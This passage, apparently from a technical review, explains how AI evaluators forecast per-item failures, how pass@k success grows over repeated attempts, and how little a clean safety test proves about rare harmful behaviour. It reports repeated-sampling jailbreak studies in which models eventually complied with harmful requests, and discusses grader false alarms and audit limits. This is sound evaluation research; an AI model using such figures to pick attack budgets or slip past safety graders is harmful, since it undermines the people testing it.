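Forecasts from probes and text-based assessors come with no explanation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe each item by what it requires. They wrote 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how much material it contains. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

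GPT-4o used the written scales to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on the items and estimated each model's ability on every scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Abilities and demands are on the same scale, so they can be compared directly. The later version of the study, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), gives the example of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solves 90.5% of GSM8K. Items in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, typically have demands of about 4 and sometimes 5, and the model solves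 13.3% of them.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each model to convert the 19 numbers for an item into a probability of success. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. The forecasts remained fairly well calibrated, with average gaps between predicted and actual success rates of 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and its score fell much further on new benchmarks.

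These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 0.7 from PredictaBoard. The 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o got 27% right on one about chemistry and 99% on one about date arithmetic. An assessor could get a good AUROC on such a mixture just by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, even if it could not do the harder task of separating right from wrong answers within one benchmark.

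On new benchmarks, the AUROC dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to their items, which do not cover all combinations of demands and include few that are hard enough to show where the best models fail. If they are right, more varied and harder items would reduce the drop. A new model would still have to take the test before anyone could build its assessor.

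### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates difficulty from results instead of written scales. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 1 higher, it succeeds 73% of the time when a = 1 and 95% when a = 3. The simpler one-parameter form sets a to 1 for every item.

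When a is positive, a model with a higher θ has a better chance of answering each item correctly. A single ability score therefore cannot represent the upgrades that Xu and Wu studied, in which some items got worse while the average rose. Multidimensional versions replace θ with a weighted sum of several abilities, k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + …, where the weights k differ between items. A new model can then be better on items that depend on one ability and worse on items that depend on another.

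Researchers estimate all these quantities from a table of which models answered which items correctly, so the method suits a new model facing known items. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They used 55 models to estimate the item parameters and treated the other ten as new, repeating this with 20 random splits.

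An evaluator learns most about a model's ability from items whose outcome is most uncertain. In the two-parameter form, the information from one answer is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail the item (P = 0.5). Krumdick and colleagues extended this idea to several abilities and chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 items, they could predict a new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Because errors on single items partly cancel in task averages, this result does not show how well the method predicts which items a model will fail. The main analysis excluded reasoning models.

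Failures are harder to predict on a new item, because no model's answers are available to show how difficult it is. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, estimated item characteristics from the question text and tested the method on 11 sets of questions. It worked well on new questions from the set used for training. When they trained on one set and tested on another, the AUROC for ranking questions by a given model's chance of success was usually close to 0.5. These values are the 90th percentile across models, so about nine in ten models had lower ones.

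Their method was better at predicting which models would answer a given question correctly. This is easier because a strong model tends to beat a weak one on most subjects, and a forecaster can use this without understanding the question.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) separates shared difficulty from the peculiarities of single models to predict mathematics scores in languages left out of the fit. It predicted the average score in a new language to within 3.2 percentage points, and a specific model's score in that language to within 6.0. Information about the languages accounted for 92% of the differences in average difficulty between them, but only 23% of the differences in how particular models performed in particular languages. Knowing that an item is hard in general would not reveal a failure like that of one 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 23% in English when its size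 and the features of the language implied 75%.

### Grouping items that improve together

All these methods need results from the model in question. To forecast a model's results before training it, researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models. A single item's results are often too noisy for that, while a curve for the whole benchmark mixes items that improve at different rates. Researchers can instead group similar items, as OpenAI did when it sorted programming problems by difficulty to forecast GPT-4's results.

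In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance trained eight small models and a 70-billion-parameter target model on the same kind of data. Each small model attempted every item 100 times, which gave each item a list of eight pass rates, ordered by model size. A clustering program grouped items with similar lists, with at least ten items per group, and set aside items that fitted no group.

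For each group, Xu, Chen and colleagues fitted the curve

y(C) = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where y is the pass rate, C is training compute and g is the score from guessing. The constants a and b control how the pass rate rises with compute, and c limits how high it can go. The curve assumes that the loss on the correct answer follows a power law and that its exponential gives the probability of success.

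An average loss, like the average logarithm in OpenAI's forecast, does not determine the average success rate. Grouping items with similar losses reduces this problem, because the exponential of a group's negative average loss is then close to its average probability of success.

Some groups show no usable trend, for instance because every small model fails all the items in them. Xu, Chen and colleagues exclude these groups, forecast the average score on the remaining, predictable items, and convert it into a score for the whole benchmark. For the conversion, they fit a smooth rising curve to the results of existing models, with its ends fixed at 0% and 100%. On BIG-Bench Hard, only 53% of items were predictable. About 34% fitted no group, and about 13% were in groups without a usable trend. On MMLU-Pro, 94% of items were predictable.

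The average error for the 70-billion-parameter model was 1.55 percentage points across eight benchmarks, and the largest was 2.68. Fitting one similar curve to each benchmark as a whole gave an average error of 3.10 points and a maximum of 6.00. On BIG-Bench Hard, the error was 0.47 points, even though nearly half the items had no forecast of their own.

Such a small error does not mean the method can foresee new abilities. The conversion works if the unpredictable items keep their usual relationship to the predictable ones. Large existing models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, can supply that relationship, but then the forecast no longer uses only small models. If a new model suddenly solved a group of items that every earlier model had failed, the conversion could not predict this.

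The result also depends on how the program forms the groups. With k-means, a standard clustering method, the average error was 3.06 points, almost the same as with no groups at all. There was only one target model of this kind, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to another.

Xu, Chen and colleagues also applied groups from their ordinary models to a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The average error rose to 3.11 points and the largest to 8.11, compared with 3.95 and 7.86 for the single curve. They reported errors only for benchmark scores and for the predictable part of each benchmark, so they have not tested whether a group's forecast pass rate is a good estimate for each of its items.

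## How do per-problem chances add up over repeated attempts?

If attempts are independent, a model's single-attempt success rate on a problem determines how likely it is to solve that problem in 10, 100 or 10,000 attempts. On any one problem, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially. But averages over many problems improve much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that the average success rate followed a power law:

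−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^−b

where k is the number of attempts, pass@k is the average over all problems, and a and b are positive constants. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how exponential curves for single problems can produce this power law.

### From one problem to an average

Let p be the single-attempt success rate on one problem. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.1, the chance that all attempts fail is 35% for 10 attempts and 0.003% for 100.

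If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from p = 0 to p = 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). After 100 attempts, this is about 1%, more than 300 times the failure rate on the problem with p = 0.1.

| Attempts | Failure, p = 0.1 | Failure, p = 0.01 | Failure, p = 0.001 | Average failure, p spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
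| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

In each of the middle columns, failure stays high for a while and then collapses. The average falls by a factor of about ten with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with b = 1. (When the failure rate F is small, −log(1 − F) is almost equal to F, so it makes little difference which of the two a researcher plots.)

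The hardest problems cause the slow decline. After 100 attempts, the 1% of problems with p below 0.01 account for 64% of the remaining failures, and the 5% with p below 0.05 account for over 99%. After 1,000 attempts, the model has solved most of that hardest 1%, and most remaining failures come from problems with p below 0.001. The decline follows a power law because, as the model solves more problems, there is always a smaller group of harder ones that accounts for most of the remaining failures. The power law in the quantization model arises similarly, from the sum of many sudden drops in loss.

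Averaging the single-attempt rates before applying the formula for one problem therefore overestimates success whenever problems differ in difficulty and the model has more than one attempt, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. In the data from Brown and colleagues, Llama 3 8B solved 27% of competition mathematics problems on a single attempt. If every problem had p = 0.27, the model would solve 98% of them within 13 attempts. It actually solved 98% within 10,000 attempts.

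### When the average follows a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems about f(p), the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p. The first gives a condition that is enough to produce a power law. If f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) when p is near zero, for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^−b

Here Γ is the gamma function, the integral of u^(b−1)·e^−u over all positive u.

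When k is large, nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with small p, for which (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The average failure rate is then roughly the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) over p, which the substitution u = kp turns into C·Γ(b)·k^(−b). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C and b are both 1, so the formula gives 1/k, close to the exact value of 1/(k + 1).

The converse theorem shows that if −log(pass@k) approaches A·k^−b, then f(p) is close to [A/Γ(b)]·p^(b−1) near zero, provided that no share of the problems has p exactly zero and the density is regular near zero. Under these conditions, a power law in the number of attempts appears if and only if the density of very hard problems also follows a power law.

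The exponent b measures how quickly problems become rarer as p approaches zero. The share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b. If b = 1, lowering x by a factor of ten leaves a tenth as many problems. If b = 0.3, it leaves half as many, so many problems are nearly impossible. Halving a small average failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many for b = 1 and about ten times as many for b = 0.3.

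How quickly the average failure rate falls with repeated attempts depends on the distribution of p, the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. If p is at least 0.05 on every problem, the rate falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds an intermediate case, in which very hard problems exist but their density vanishes faster than any power of p as p approaches 0. The average failure rate then falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential.

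Levi had already derived a power law in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). In this notation, the exponent b equals α. The theorems show that the exponent depends only on the distribution near p = 0.

### What the data show

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on data from seven Pythia models, which had each made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The fitted exponent rose with model size, from 0.19 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.37 for the 12-billion-parameter model. According to the fitted curves, the larger model solves 1.6% of problems in one attempt, 47% within 100 attempts and 87% within 10,000, while the smaller model solves 0.03%, 4% and 26%.

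They also used data from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who had repeatedly tried to get leading models of that year to comply with 159 harmful requests. Results for six of the seven models followed power laws, with exponents between 0.26 and 0.49. For these models and the Pythia models, the measured single-attempt rates clustered near zero roughly as the theory requires.

The seventh model, Llama 3 8B, complied with more requests as attempts increased, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline. In principle, the average failure rate must eventually fall this way on any finite test that contains no impossible problems. For example, the average over 128 problems is an average of 128 exponentials, and once k is well above 1/p for the hardest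 problem, that problem's exponential accounts for nearly all of what is left.

Two parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. The theorems describe what happens when average success approaches 100%, so they cannot by themselves explain a power law for a model that solves only 26% of problems after 10,000 attempts. For that model, the explanation depends on how well the whole fitted distribution matches the data. Schaeffer and colleagues' plots, which show failure on each problem falling exponentially, do not test whether attempts were independent. They calculated each curve from the total number of successes on the problem, using a formula that ignores the order of the attempts and gives a nearly exponential curve for small k even if the successes came in clusters.

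Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, found a similar exponent on different problems. They ran Llama 3.1 8B 100 times on each programming problem in HumanEval, and the failure rate at high k gave an exponent of 0.34. They then estimated the exponent again by simulating rounds in which the model tries every unsolved problem once. The remaining problems get harder on average each round, and the ratio of unsolved to newly solved problems should rise linearly with slope 1/b. The slope also gave an exponent of 0.34. Both estimates used the same recorded attempts, so their agreement is better evidence for the mathematics than for the exponent's value.

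When the exponent b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because a few problems take so long. If a model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, the number solved grows only as the total number of attempts to the power b. With b = 0.34, ten times as many attempts solve 2.2 times as many problems. Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to try each problem once and return to the failures later. On a set of real software repairs, this solved the same number of problems with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

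All these figures are based on the assumption that someone can recognise a correct answer when it appears. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. Pass@k can therefore greatly overstate how useful extra attempts are to a user who can't reliably check answers.

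### Forecasting from fewer attempts

The usual way to forecast pass@k is to measure it for small k and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes, fitted by least squares. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting the distribution of p instead. Their distributional estimator works as follows:

1. Count the successes on each problem in n attempts.
2. Choose a family of distributions, such as a beta distribution rescaled so that its maximum can be below 1.
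3. Divide the range of p into bins, and find the distribution that best matches the number of problems in each. Problems without any success go into the bin between 0 and 1/n.
4. Calculate pass@k for any k as 1 minus the integral of (1 − p)^k·f(p), and read off the exponent.

The third step uses the number of problems with no successes, which a straight-line fit cannot use. The exact success rates of these problems are unknown, but their number helps determine the shape of the distribution near zero.

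With all the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents. To compare their accuracy with less data, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial results with a known exponent b and applied both methods to only some of the problems and attempts. The relative error, |estimated b − true b|/b, was about ten times smaller for the distributional estimator than for least squares. The distributional estimator reached the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. These figures come only from artificial data, although the estimator also did well when the assumed family of distributions was wrong.

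Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, soon found faults in both methods. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, they point out that least squares treats the estimates for different k as independent and equally noisy, though they come from the same attempts and differ in noise. A straight line fitted to results for few attempts can also mispredict the results for many. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 90% of problems, while the other 10% are mostly very hard, with p following a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1. A line through the results for 1 and 10 attempts would predict a failure rate of 0.11% after 10,000 attempts. The true rate would be 1.46%, because almost all the remaining failures would be on the hard group.

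The distributional estimator's use of bins led it to assign too many problems a near-zero chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems provide little information about failure at large k.

The comparison covered mathematics, programming and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the reference. Given only 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, the new method came closest to the true curves. The earlier estimator consistently underestimated success at large k, which for harmful requests makes a model look safer than it is.

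In an artificial test with 64 problems, evenly spread success chances and four attempts per problem, the earlier estimator was typically off by 17 percentage points on pass@1,000, and the new fit by 0.4. Choosing problems adaptively reduced these errors to 5 and 0.2 points. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from that of the better fit.

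Their comparison is less informative about least squares. In the version they describe, the success rate itself is proportional to a power of k, so predictions can exceed 100%, and often did. The curve that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted, −log(pass@k) = a·k^−b, cannot predict a success rate above 100%, so a regression based on it might have done better.

### Attempts that depend on one another

The formula (1 − p)^k gives the wrong chance that all k attempts fail if the attempts share a cause of success or failure. At temperature 0, for example, 100 attempts should be no better than one. Weaker dependence can also cause large errors. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem is 20% in half of all sessions and zero in the other half, for an average of 10%. The chance that all 100 attempts in one session fail is then 50%, not the 0.003% the formula gives.

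*UpSkill* (2026) suggests a rough correction that replaces k with an effective number of attempts, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between the successes of any two attempts. In the example, ρ is 0.11, so 100 attempts count as about 8 independent ones. The corrected failure rate is 42%, which is much closer to the true rate but still too low.

For ordinary sampling, this kind of dependence seems to be small. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of the 1-billion-parameter model and estimated a correlation of only 0.0007 between attempts at the same problem, beyond what the problem's difficulty explains, but they tested only one small model with fixed settings. The data on harmful requests were less clean, because Hughes and colleagues worked in batches of 60 and stopped once a request had succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the effect minor, but think it explains why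 their two estimates of the exponent agreed less well on these data than on mathematics.

Dependence between attempts can also help. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) describes a way to coordinate parallel attempts so that they cover the model's possible answers more evenly, while each attempt still follows the model's normal probabilities. With p = 0.1, ten independent attempts all fail 35% of the time, but ten perfectly spaced ones could include a success every time. The theory also doesn't apply when a model revises its earlier failed answers, because p changes from one attempt to the next.

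### Impossible problems and very small probabilities

If the model can never solve some share z of the problems, pass@k levels off at 1 − z. Suppose 5% of problems are impossible and the chance of success per attempt, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the rest. The failure rate is 5.9% after 100 attempts and still 5.0% after 10,000. A forecaster who fitted a pure power law to the early results would expect the failure rate to keep falling toward zero.

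A few attempts per problem cannot distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which half the problems have a per-attempt success chance of p = 0.3 and the other half have p = 0, so pass@k can never exceed 50%. When they divided a small number of attempts equally among the problems, their estimator counted some impossible problems as hard ones, and its forecast was too high. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems brought the forecast down to the right level much sooner.

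Even 10,000 attempts per problem provide little information about success rates below about 1 in 10,000. Suppose 5 of 128 problems remain unsolved after that many attempts. If their success rates are all 1 in 100,000, a million attempts at each would almost certainly solve all five. If the rates are all 1 in 100 million, a million attempts at each would probably solve none, and pass@k would stay at 96%. The forecast for a million attempts therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution below the range anyone has measured. Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 10,000 attempts, and note that AI companies need forecasts for attempt counts several orders of magnitude larger.

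The exponent also depends on which problems are in the test. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results that follow a neat curve. A model could have a different exponent on another set of problems, so a forecast for repeated attempts at known problems does not apply to new queries.

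## What does a clean test say about a rare behaviour?

A clean test, one that finds no case of a harmful behaviour, can only put an upper limit on the behaviour's true rate. That limit depends on the number of queries. It holds only if the queries are independent and resemble real use, and if the grader (the person or program that labels each response) recognises the behaviour.

### The rule of three

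Suppose the behaviour occurs with probability p in each of m independent trials. The chance that no trial shows it is (1 − p)^m. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: if m trials show no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/m. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

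The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients in the series.

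If a language model never shows a behaviour in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on the behaviour's rate is 3 in 10,000. The behaviour could still occur 3,000 times in 10 million queries. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

Public safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026) reviewed eight of them in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the largest had 2,100 items. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful responses. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 such requests would still give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time.

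One observed event raises the upper limit only from 3/m to about 4.7/m. More importantly, a confirmed event rules out the possibility that the model never misbehaves. A clean sample can't rule this out because its lower limit is always zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Testers who look for many behaviours at once need more confidence in each limit. If 20 independent limits each have a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 64%. To keep that overall chance below 5%, testers can allow each limit only a 0.25% chance of being too low, which raises the limit from 3/m to 6/m. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats the general problem.

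Behaviours that nobody has thought of are even harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten kinds. They found none, which under these assumptions ruled out new kinds with a rate above 2.9 per 100,000. For a single known behaviour and a perfect grader, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.4 per 100,000.

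### Expected events and the chance of at least one

If a behaviour has rate p, the expected number of events in n queries is np. The chance of at least one event, called the aggregate risk, is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or approximately 1 − e^(−np). The table compares the expected number of events with the aggregate risk for a rate of one in a million.

| Queries | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
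| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

The expected number of events and the probability of at least one event are nearly equal when both are small, so they are easy to confuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) equate them in a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which considers a million queries at a rate of one event per million. The expected number there is 1, but the probability of at least one event is about 63%.

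The expected number of events is more useful when harms add up, as with wrong medical advice to many separate users. The chance of at least one event matters more when a single event would be a disaster. That chance depends on whether events cluster. If they came in bursts of ten because users repeated successful prompts, a million queries would still produce one event on average, but the chance of any event would fall from 63% to about 10%.

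### What the tester believed beforehand

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the test results. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the average estimate after K events in m trials is

(K + a)/(m + a + b)

The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, sets a and b to ½. The estimate is then (K + ½)/(m + 1), the formula that Williams and colleagues used to avoid rates of zero. The table shows how many events in 10 million queries each of three priors implies after 10,000 clean trials.

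| Prior | Average estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = ½) | 500 | 1,900 |
| Informative (a = 1, b = 99,999) | 91 | 270 |

Under the uniform prior, all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the resulting limit matches the rule of three. The informative prior could suit a tester who expects a rate of 1 in 100,000 because an earlier model had that rate. That tester would have predicted 100 events before the test, and 10,000 clean trials lower that estimate by only 9%.

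The choice between standard priors hardly matters when there are many events. If the 10,000 trials had contained 100 events, the uniform and Jeffreys estimates would differ by half a percent. With no events, they differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends a prior that uses all the available information over a standard one that ignores it. This is difficult for a new AI model because an earlier model's record may not apply to it.

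Kaur shows that a clean test can barely change a tester's estimate of how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose the tester thinks a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, with equal probability. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers it to 7%, so the same benchmark can provide good evidence about more common failures.

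### Related prompts and unrepresentative prompts

Test authors often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Testers can roughly correct for this, as for dependent attempts, by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose 10,000 prompts come from 400 templates with 25 versions each. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test gives about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts. A clean result is then consistent with a rate as high as 10 in 10,000, instead of 3 in 10,000.

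The correction is only approximate for zero counts. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 6 in 10,000, so the simple correction is too pessimistic, but the limit is still twice the one given by the rule of three. If all versions of a template always gave the same result, the test would be equivalent to only 400 prompts, and the limit would be 75 in 10,000.

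Sampling several responses to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses (a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Similarly, an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous response, has run one trial rather than 100, and would have to start over for a second, independent trial.

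Even when its prompts are independent, a clean test puts an upper limit on the behaviour's rate only for prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

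An unrepresentative test can miss differences in how often models fail after release. Four successive OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the company's test of difficult prompts about extremism. Williams and colleagues measured their failure rates after release as 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses, respectively. The lowest rate can represent only a case or two, so its exact ratio to the others means little.

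### When most alarms are false

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches only a share s of real cases, the rule-of-three limit becomes 3/(s·m), which is 3.3/m at 90% sensitivity and 6/m at 50%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they included, before relying on a report of zero events.

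False alarms cause more trouble when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader catches 90% of real cases but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. In 10 million responses, the grader would catch about 90 of the 100 real cases and flag about 10,000 harmless responses.

| | Real cases | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
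| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 flags, or 0.9%, are real. Someone who took the flagged share as the true rate would overestimate it about a hundredfold. A change in the model would also be hard to detect reliably from the number of flags. If the true rate doubled, the expected number would rise by 90, but the number varies by about 100 between samples by chance.

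A tester can subtract the expected false alarms, but only after measuring their rate very precisely. If the false-alarm rate were actually 1.01 per 1,000 instead of 1, it would add 100 flags, more than all the real cases produce. To estimate the rate with a standard error of 1%, the tester needs about 10,000 false alarms, which requires about 10 million responses already known to be harmless.

A clean record also doesn't show that a grader makes no false alarms. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 250,000. Every positive is real if the test never gives false positives, but only 4.9% are real if its false-positive rate is 1 in 13,000. Reducing the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% would then lower that share slightly, to 4.5%. A test with that false-positive rate would have a 37% chance of producing no false positives in 13,000 healthy people.

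*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire when they are used in later calculations. For example, a cautious doctor might use the rule-of-three limit, 3 in 13,000, as the false-positive rate. The doctor would then calculate that 1.7% of positive results are real, and might dismiss a patient who is actually ill.

The usual remedy is two-stage review, where a cheap grader screens everything and a more careful one checks the flags. Suppose the second reviewer recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. Of the 10,090 flags, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain, so the share of real cases rises from 0.9% to 45%. If the second reviewer wrongly confirmed only 0.1% of the false alarms, the share would rise to 89%.

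At three minutes per flag, the second stage takes about 500 hours, or more than six hours for each real case it confirms. The two stages together also miss 19 of the 100 real cases, while the first stage alone misses 10. If both reviewers make the same errors, such as mistaking violent fiction for real threats, the second will remove fewer false alarms than estimated here.

Reviewers who read only the flagged responses also cannot find the 10 cases that the first grader missed. Those cases are among nearly 10 million unflagged responses, a rate of about one in a million. To confirm by random checks that the rate is no higher than that, reviewers would need to read about 3 million unflagged responses and find no missed cases.

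### When a few events do most of the harm

Counting events treats them all as equally bad. Harm is heavy-tailed if a small share of events causes much of the total. If 999 of every 1,000 events cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the expected cost per event is about $1,100.

A tester who collects 100 events has a 90% chance of seeing no expensive ones. The average cost in the sample is then $100, 11 times too low. In the other 10% of cases, the average is over $10,000, at least nine times too high. The estimates would be right on average over many samples, but most testers have only one, and it will usually understate the harm.

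For some distributions, more data does not solve the problem. If the share of events that cost more than x dollars falls in proportion to 1/x, or more slowly, the expected cost is infinite, and the sample average tends to keep growing as more events come in.

The worst events are also the hardest to rule out. If the behaviour in this example occurs once in 100,000 responses, the million-dollar version occurs once in 100 million. Showing that its rate is no higher than that would take about 300 million clean trials.

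Tests of self-driving cars face the same problem. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

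A failure-free drive only shows that the cars are probably no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, since the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars with a death rate 20% lower than people's would have to drive to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer.

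| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test fleet would take 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone and would also need other methods, such as simulation.

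*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. This is the argument for an informative prior, which can greatly reduce the distance required. But the result then depends on whether that earlier confidence was justified, and a few million miles without a death can barely test that.

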